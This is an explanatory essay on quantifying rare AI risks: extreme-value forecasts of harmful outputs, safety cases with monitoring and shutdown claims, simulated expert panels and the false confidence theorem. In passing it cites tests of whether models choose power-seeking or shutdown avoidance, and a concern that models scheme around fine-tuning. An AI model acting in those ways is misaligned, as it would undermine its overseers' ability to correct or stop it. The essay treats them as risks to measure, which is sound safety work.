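A count of harmful answers leaves out prompts that could have produced one but didn't. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that they refuse 999 times may get a harmful answer on the next attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They measure this probability for each test prompt and use the highest values to forecast the highest probability among the far larger number of prompts in deployment.

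The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution, after suitable rescaling. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the largest scores follow the Gumbel type. The logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score then falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

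Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−9 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−6, so the exponent shrinks by a third. The method then forecasts 10^−4 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in a million. Small errors in the test grow quickly. If the exponent at 1,000 prompts were 5.5 or 6.5 instead of 6, the forecast for a million would be 5.6% or 0.36%.

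To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results for up to 90,000 prompts, or simulated deployments of up to 500,000. They also tested misaligned actions by giving a model 100,000 sets of developer instructions and checking whether it would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The alternative method in the table fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

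| Forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst misuse prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of misuse prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output in a misuse deployment | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of developer instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The extreme-value method is clearly better, but its average error is still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts for the worst misuse prompt were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

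Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, because this takes little compute. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word anywhere in them. The average error for the worst prompt was only 0.17, which suggests that the method can work for more realistic outcomes.

The forecasts have no coverage guarantee, and they assume that deployment prompts come from the same source as test prompts. They can fail even when that assumption holds. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses a trick that always works and has nothing in common with other prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing it, and the ten highest scores would then provide no evidence that it exists. A deployment of a million prompts would include about 20 prompts that use the trick.

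A later paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), fine-tunes models so that the same extreme-value method forecasts their risk more accurately. This may make failures easier to predict without making them rarer.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights them. Suppose a prompt produces harmful answers half the time from the unsafe version and 1 time in 10,000 from the real one. Each harmful answer from the unsafe version counts as about 0.0002 of an answer, and 500 samples can estimate the real rate quite precisely, whereas 500 samples from the real model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers. The method gives a rate for each prompt tested, so a developer still has to know which prompts matter. It can also miss a kind of harmful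 answer that the unsafe version rarely gives.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of rare, extreme resource use in 12 models, two of them frontier models, over a fixed distribution of prompts. It notes that a simulation OpenAI uses to predict behaviour in deployment loses resolution when events are rare enough.

### When nobody can sample the harm

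Supporters of coverage can accept these limits and certify only what the tests sampled. After 100,000 clean prompts, the 95% bound is 3 in 100,000 for prompts from the same source, and a developer who wants a lower bound needs more data or a further assumption. The developer can, for example, divide the harm into steps that are easier to sample. 30,000 clean cases can show that a warning event happens in at most 1 case in 10,000, and 300 clean runs that start from such an event can show that it leads to harm at most 1% of the time. Together, these results bound the harm at one in a million with at least 90% confidence. Direct testing would take about 2.3 million clean cases to reach the same bound. But the 300 starting events must resemble those that occur in real use.

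Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards also requires assuming that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence when failures are very rare. Littlewood and Strigini explain that independence is unlikely because an input that defeats one program is often difficult for another.

Supporters of credence can add evidence from outside the test. Littlewood and Strigini agree that a good development record and a long clean test together justify more confidence than either does alone, but expect the gain to be modest. Assessors also have to defend their prior, even if conservative Bayesian inference reduces it to a single stated credence.

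Some catastrophes have no useful reference class. If an AI system has never helped cause a disaster of a certain kind, an assessor could compare it with earlier AI systems, industrial accidents or new technologies in general, and each comparison would give a different rate. Waiting for a record isn't practical either, because a developer would need about 30 million years without a catastrophe to support the limit of one in ten million per year in Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case. Running a million copies for 30 years wouldn't be equivalent, because the copies share flaws and could all fail in the same circumstances.

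Engineers have sometimes responded by relying less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for British nuclear plants under which safety software was assumed to fail at least once in every 10,000 demands on average, so other protection had to provide the rest of the required reliability. Guidance for civil aircraft set no numerical target for software errors, because no available method could support one. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the later international standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, even though it also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

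An AI developer can similarly limit what a model is able to do, test the steps it can sample, and state a credence for the rest. As in conservative inference, doubt about the assumptions then matters most. If the developer is only 99% sure that the milestone tests' starting points represent real use, and assumes the worst if they don't, the 1 in 16,600 becomes about 1 in 100. The developer could lower that figure with evidence that the starting points are realistic, but not with more runs from the same ones.

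## Whether expert credences deserve trust

When tests can't reach a harm, most of a developer's estimate has to come from the prior. Suppose one expert's prior carries as much weight as having seen one harmful output in 100 prompts, and another's as much as one in 100,000. Their initial estimates of the harm rate differ by a factor of 1,000. After both see 300 clean prompts, the first expects harm once in 400 prompts and the second once in 100,300, so they still differ by a factor of about 250. It would take nearly 100,000 clean prompts to bring them within a factor of two. With less evidence than that, anyone who uses the estimate is mostly trusting the expert's judgment.

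### A safety case scored claim by claim

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to work out how much confidence a safety case can support. They used the cyber template by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, whose top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and expanded one fragment of it. The fragment deals with kinds of attack that nobody has seen before. A developer can't test for those in advance, so it promises to take the model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. Three claims support the promise:

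1. Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
2. The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
3. The developer takes the model offline within one day of the safety case's top claim becoming false.

Barrett and colleagues scored the fragment with Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge a case first by its logic, and also by its probability, its response to challenges and the risks that remain. To satisfy the logical criterion, a case must include the hidden assumptions, called side-claims, that make each step follow. In the fragment, one side-claim is that the three activities follow each other without delay, and another is that a successful shutdown drill represents a real emergency.

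Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, they might find evidence that the company wouldn't follow its shutdown protocol under pressure. The author must answer each defeater, or show that the remaining doubt is minor, before anyone assigns probabilities.

Assessors also compare their credence in a claim before and after seeing the evidence. A rise from 90% to only 91% means the evidence added very little support, even though the final credence is high.

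### How small doubts add up

The fragment has seven components that need a probability: three pieces of evidence, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim about delays. Barrett and colleagues made up values to show the arithmetic. These give 48% confidence in detection, 81% in the update and 56% in the shutdown. All three must succeed, so the confidence that they do is

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 0.22

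Doubt about delays can only lower this, and Barrett and colleagues report a result of about 20%.

A more cautious method adds up the doubts. The three doubts are 52%, 19% and 44%, which total 115%, so the method can't guarantee any confidence at all. Its advantage is that the result holds however the claims depend on each other. (Barrett and colleagues say the sum is exact when the doubts are independent, but it is exact only when no two of them can be true together.)

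Barrett and colleagues then asked what it would take to reach 95% confidence in the fragment. If all seven components have the same probability, each needs about 99.3%, because 0.993^7 is 0.952. Dividing the remaining 5% doubt equally among the seven gives nearly the same answer, with 0.71% doubt for each. They doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% for a claim about how executives will behave in an emergency. A full safety case is much larger than the fragment. With 100 such components at 99.3% each, overall confidence would be about 50%, and reaching 95% would take 99.95% for each.

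These figures assume that every component is necessary. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use, because both produce very low confidence for any large argument. They still consider multiplication exactly right for this fragment, where each stage depends on the one before. For other arguments, they choose a formula based on how the claims work together. The table shows their results for three supporting claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

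| How the three claims support the main one | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their dependence is unknown | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | 61% |
| All are necessary, and success at one stage makes the next likelier | 76% |
| Each covers an equal share of the problem | 85% |
| The first covers everything the others cover | 90% |
| Each removes doubts independently of the others | 99.7% |

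The choice of formula therefore matters more than any plausible error in the three inputs. The averaging formula in the fourth row needs particular care. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, three sets of hazards carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and the assessors have 90%, 95% and 80% confidence that the system handles each. The weighted average, 90.5%, is a reasonable credence that the system will handle the next hazard it meets, if hazards arise in those proportions. But confidence that the system handles all three sets can be at most 80%, because a joint claim can't be more probable than its least probable part.

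### Language models as the experts

To get the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They replaced the human experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

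To test the panel, the researchers asked it 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All had opened after the model's training data ended, and their answers were already known. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the Metaculus forecasters and had a better calibration score. Calibration measures whether, for example, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Disagreement within the panel also tended to be greater on questions it got wrong, although this could be chance (p = 0.053).

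The result is encouraging, but good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The sample is also small. If ten events each have a 70% chance, the share that happens has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points.

The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was sound. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, including the one for the concern that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. The estimate for the eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning, was 19%. Across ten runs of the procedure, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points.

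Barrett and colleagues see this consistency as an advantage over human judgement. It shows that the procedure is repeatable, which is useful for an auditor, but not that the answers are right. Averaging 50 copies cuts a random error of 20 points in each to about 3 if the errors are independent, but it doesn't reduce a 20-point bias that all the copies share from their training. Favouring copies that rarely change their answers could also mean favouring those that don't update when they should.

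### How far human experts disagree

Recent risk models use expert estimates to fill in the steps between a model's capabilities and actual harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that these steps are necessary because a capability score is only one input to a risk estimate. Harm also depends on who attacks, how often and how successfully. They add that safety cases are not meant to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. Even in Barrett and colleagues' fragment, low confidence that the model will be offline within a week is not the same as a high probability of a damaging attack.

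*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to get the missing figures. The researchers choose a benchmark task to represent each level of capability, then ask experts how much a model at that level would change each part of an attack. The experts investigate the question, discuss it and estimate again, and the researchers combine their answers. The questions follow a four-step format designed to reduce overconfidence.

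In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates for one risk model. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and damage, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the benchmark task became harder, and varied widely in how confident they were in judging their own uncertainty.

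Disagreement about quantities matters because a risk model multiplies them. If one expert's estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each three times another's, their estimates of total risk differ by a factor of 27. Closer agreement on probabilities may help less than it seems to. Estimates of 0.1% and 2% are less than two percentage points apart, but the second implies 20 times as much risk.

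The study also used language models as experts. Their probabilities closely followed those of the human experts, but they gave lower estimates for quantities and a lower total risk, and the gap grew with task difficulty. They were also less uncertain than the human experts, especially about more capable AI. This combination is worrying because the human experts disagreed most about the harder tasks, where there is little experience to learn from. The comparison doesn't show which group was wrong, because nobody knows the true risk.

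Questions with known answers would give better evidence about simulated experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes a framework for evaluating them, cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of future scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and had a positive bias. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still saw promise in simulating experts, partly because few people know both AI development and a particular field of risk, and their time is expensive.

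### What a track record can settle

Barrett and colleagues explain confidence in a safety case by comparing it to a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sun have been wrong one time in 20, and that record is a good guide to the future, listeners can be 95% confident in the next sunny forecast. This is a coverage argument, so to apply it to safety cases, a developer would need a record of many earlier cases whose top claims had turned out true or false, and frontier AI doesn't have one.

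Some parts of a safety case are much easier to check than others. For example, the cyber template includes the claim that the model did not beat a baseline on a set of hacking tasks, and the test result shows whether this is true. Experts can also forecast the next model's score, whether a red team will break the safeguards within 40 hours, or what share of planted attacks a monitor will catch. A developer can check the accuracy of these forecasts within weeks.

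It is harder to test whether executives would shut down a profitable model within a day. An unannounced drill provides some evidence, but people may behave differently when real money is at stake. The top claim of "no unacceptable risk" sets no threshold for what is unacceptable, so it may never have a definite outcome.

Scoring also does little to distinguish between small probabilities. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance and another gives it 1%. If it doesn't happen, their scores are 0.000001 and 0.0001, which are almost equally good. By the rule of three, the 1% figure would look doubtful only after about 300 independent forecasts of this kind with no catastrophe.

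An expert's good record of forecasting benchmark scores could justify some trust in their view of catastrophe, but only if the two kinds of question need similar skills. Assuming that they do is another exchangeability judgement, and a fairly bold one.

### Satellites and false confidence

Another objection is that a credence can mislead even if the expert makes no mistake. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) illustrates this with the calculation satellite operators use to decide whether to avoid an approaching object.

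Suppose two satellites will collide if their centres pass within 5 metres, and tracking data suggest that they will pass 25 metres apart. The data have random errors, so the operator spreads credence over the possible distances and adds up the part below 5 metres. With a typical tracking error of 17.5 metres, the probability of collision is about 1.5%. With an error of 100 metres it drops to 0.12%, and with 800 metres to 0.002%. Worse data make the satellites look safer because the same total credence spreads over a larger area, which leaves less of it in the small region where they collide.

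Even if the best estimate is a direct hit, the probability can't exceed

1 − e^(−R²/2S²)

where R is the collision distance and S is the tracking error. The table applies this to the 5-metre example. The last column shows what happens if the operator acts only above a probability of 0.044%, the level at which a NASA team classes an approach as high risk.

| Tracking error | Highest possible collision probability | Head-on collisions that the threshold catches |
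|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | 0.50% | 91% |
| 100 metres | 0.12% | 65% |
| 170 metres | 0.043% | None |

With an error of 50 metres, the operator will always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, even when they are about to collide. Balch and colleagues report that errors of hundreds of metres are common.

Their theorem generalises the problem. For any true value of an unknown quantity, there is a false claim about it that will almost certainly receive a credence as close to 100% as you like. The proof is short:

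1. Take a very small region around the true value.
2. The credence is spread smoothly, so a small enough region almost always receives very little of it.
3. The claim that the value lies outside the region is false, but it receives nearly all the credence.

The theorem covers most posteriors over continuous quantities, and collecting more data doesn't avoid it, because one can always choose a smaller region. The false claim is often harmless. For example, if a model's harm rate is 0.3%, it doesn't matter that an assessor is almost certain the rate isn't between 0.29999% and 0.30001%. The false claim becomes a problem when the small region is the dangerous one.

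Suppose an assessor lists 1,000 goals that an AI model might have, only one of them dangerous, and gives each the same credence. The assessor starts 99.9% confident that the model is safe. Seeing a warning sign that dangerous models show ten times as often as safe ones lowers that confidence only to 99%, even if the model does have the dangerous goal.

### What a Bayesian can answer

A Bayesian can reply that the low collision probabilities are correct. If objects approach from all over a wide area and are tracked with a 50-metre error, only about one in 200 of those that appear headed for a direct hit will actually hit. The theorem describes what the operator will believe given that a collision is coming, but the operator wants to know the chance of a collision given that belief.

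The right response to bad data also depends on what the operator can do. Moving a satellite 100 metres when the tracking error is 800 metres hardly changes the risk, so it would be better to pay for more tracking. An operator who does nothing because the probability of avoiding a collision is 99.998% has made a poor decision, although the probability is sound.

Balch and colleagues want a guarantee instead, and propose acting whenever the regions of uncertainty around the two satellites overlap. This limits the share of real collisions that the operator misses. It could also require a great many manoeuvres, because a 95% region for the distance between satellites extends nearly 2 kilometres when the tracking error is 800 metres.

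The Bayesian reply works only if the prior is right. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) notes that the standard calculation in effect uses a flat prior, which treats all positions as equally likely. A satellite operator could replace it with the recorded frequencies of close approaches, and Balch and colleagues concede in a footnote that a posterior built on such frequencies might count as an objective probability. The assessor with 1,000 goals has no such frequencies. One dangerous goal on a list of 1,000 doesn't mean that one model in 1,000 has it, and dividing that goal into 50 varieties would change the probability a flat prior assigns to it.

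This problem affects claims such as "the harm rate is below 0.57%" much less. With independent prompts and a uniform prior, the credence bound nearly matches the Clopper–Pearson bound, so such a claim, when false, reaches 95% credence in only about 5% of tests. An assessor should worry more about a claim that rules out a small set of dangerous possibilities without a test that could detect them.

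### The case against any number

Some safety engineers think confidence in a safety argument shouldn't be expressed as a number. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods for doing so. They changed the inventors' own examples to see whether the results stayed sensible. Nine methods gave implausible results, and they had no suitable example for the other three.

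One method combined evidence about 21 hazards into a score for overall safety. When the evidence for one hazard almost completely failed, the score fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the system still passed. When Graydon and Holloway then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the score dropped to 0.079. In another method, reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

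The inventors had also done little to test their methods. Only two of the 12 methods had any empirical assessment. One assessment was an experiment with 31 master's students, and in the other, 21 safety experts gave their opinions after a presentation. Graydon and Holloway don't reject probability theory, but they think a number nobody has validated can be worse than a verbal judgement, because people trust it more. Many practitioners seem to agree. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

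Bloomfield and Rushby answer that most of these failures come from applying arithmetic to bad arguments. In Assurance 2.0, a hazard with failed evidence would stop the assessment before anyone calculated a probability. Their formula also handles doubt about the hazard list more sensibly, giving 89.9% confidence in safety when confidence in the list is 99.9%, and 76.5% when it is 85%. This answers the counterexamples, but it doesn't provide the studies Graydon and Holloway asked for, which would test whether different assessors reach similar figures, whether equally good arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether low scores predict accidents.

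Instead of giving a number, assessors can list the doubts about a case, called defeaters, and answer them. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an early statement of this method, bases confidence on the record of defeaters and how they were treated. A single unanswered defeater leaves the top claim unsupported, however strong the rest of the case is. Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of challenge: by the team, by colleagues who didn't work on the case, and by outsiders. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

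A list of answered doubts, or defeaters, doesn't show how many remain, but the overlap between reviewers' lists gives a hint. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 defeaters and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second has found half of the first's list. If the second also found half of all defeaters, there are about 30 in total, and the two reviewers have missed about five. This estimate is probably too low, because both reviewers are likely to overlook the same difficult ones.

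Somebody has to decide which remaining doubts are small enough to accept. This is awkward in the cyber fragment, where monitoring is there to catch attacks that nobody can foresee, so assessing doubt about the monitoring requires estimating the harm from those attacks. Calling that doubt "minor" is still a judgement about probability, and other people may understand the word differently. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. They also give the opposite example of the Challenger space shuttle, whose managers relied on low numerical estimates of risk while engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather.

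### Making a credence accountable

A developer can make its credence about a rare catastrophe easier to challenge, even though it can't prove the credence is right. It should first publish the prior and the evidence separately, so that a regulator with a different prior can redo the calculation. If the experts can't state a complete prior, the developer can use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only one point on it.

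The developer should also publish the experts' individual answers before combining them. Suppose a release is worthwhile if the chance of a serious accident is below 0.5%, and three experts put it at 0.1%, 0.3% and 2%. The average is 0.8%, which rules out the release, while the median is 0.3%, which allows it. Readers given only one of these figures would not see that the decision depended on how the developer combined the answers.

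Sensitivity analysis shows which disagreements matter. In Barrett and colleagues' fragment, perfect confidence in the update and shutdown would still leave overall confidence at no more than 48%, because detection is the weakest stage, and more shutdown drills can't raise that limit. Wilson and colleagues describe giving a range, such as 25% to 50%, when an assessor's knowledge doesn't support a single figure. If the whole range falls on one side of the decision threshold, the experts don't need to agree any further.

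Outside reviewers help most if they can see the data and publish a figure that differs from the developer's. METR's reviews of Anthropic's ratings partly allow this. Touzet and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with a limit set in advance. A fixed limit prevents a developer from deciding what counts as acceptable after seeing its own estimate.

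Finally, experts should record forecasts that could be proven wrong. Alongside a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, an expert could give a 20% chance that a red team will find a serious flaw within three months, and a 5% chance that monitoring will miss more than one planted attack in ten. Comparing these forecasts with the results over several releases would show whether the expert tends to be overconfident. If red teams found serious flaws after half of the releases, a regulator would have good reason to doubt the 0.1% as well, even though no catastrophe had happened.
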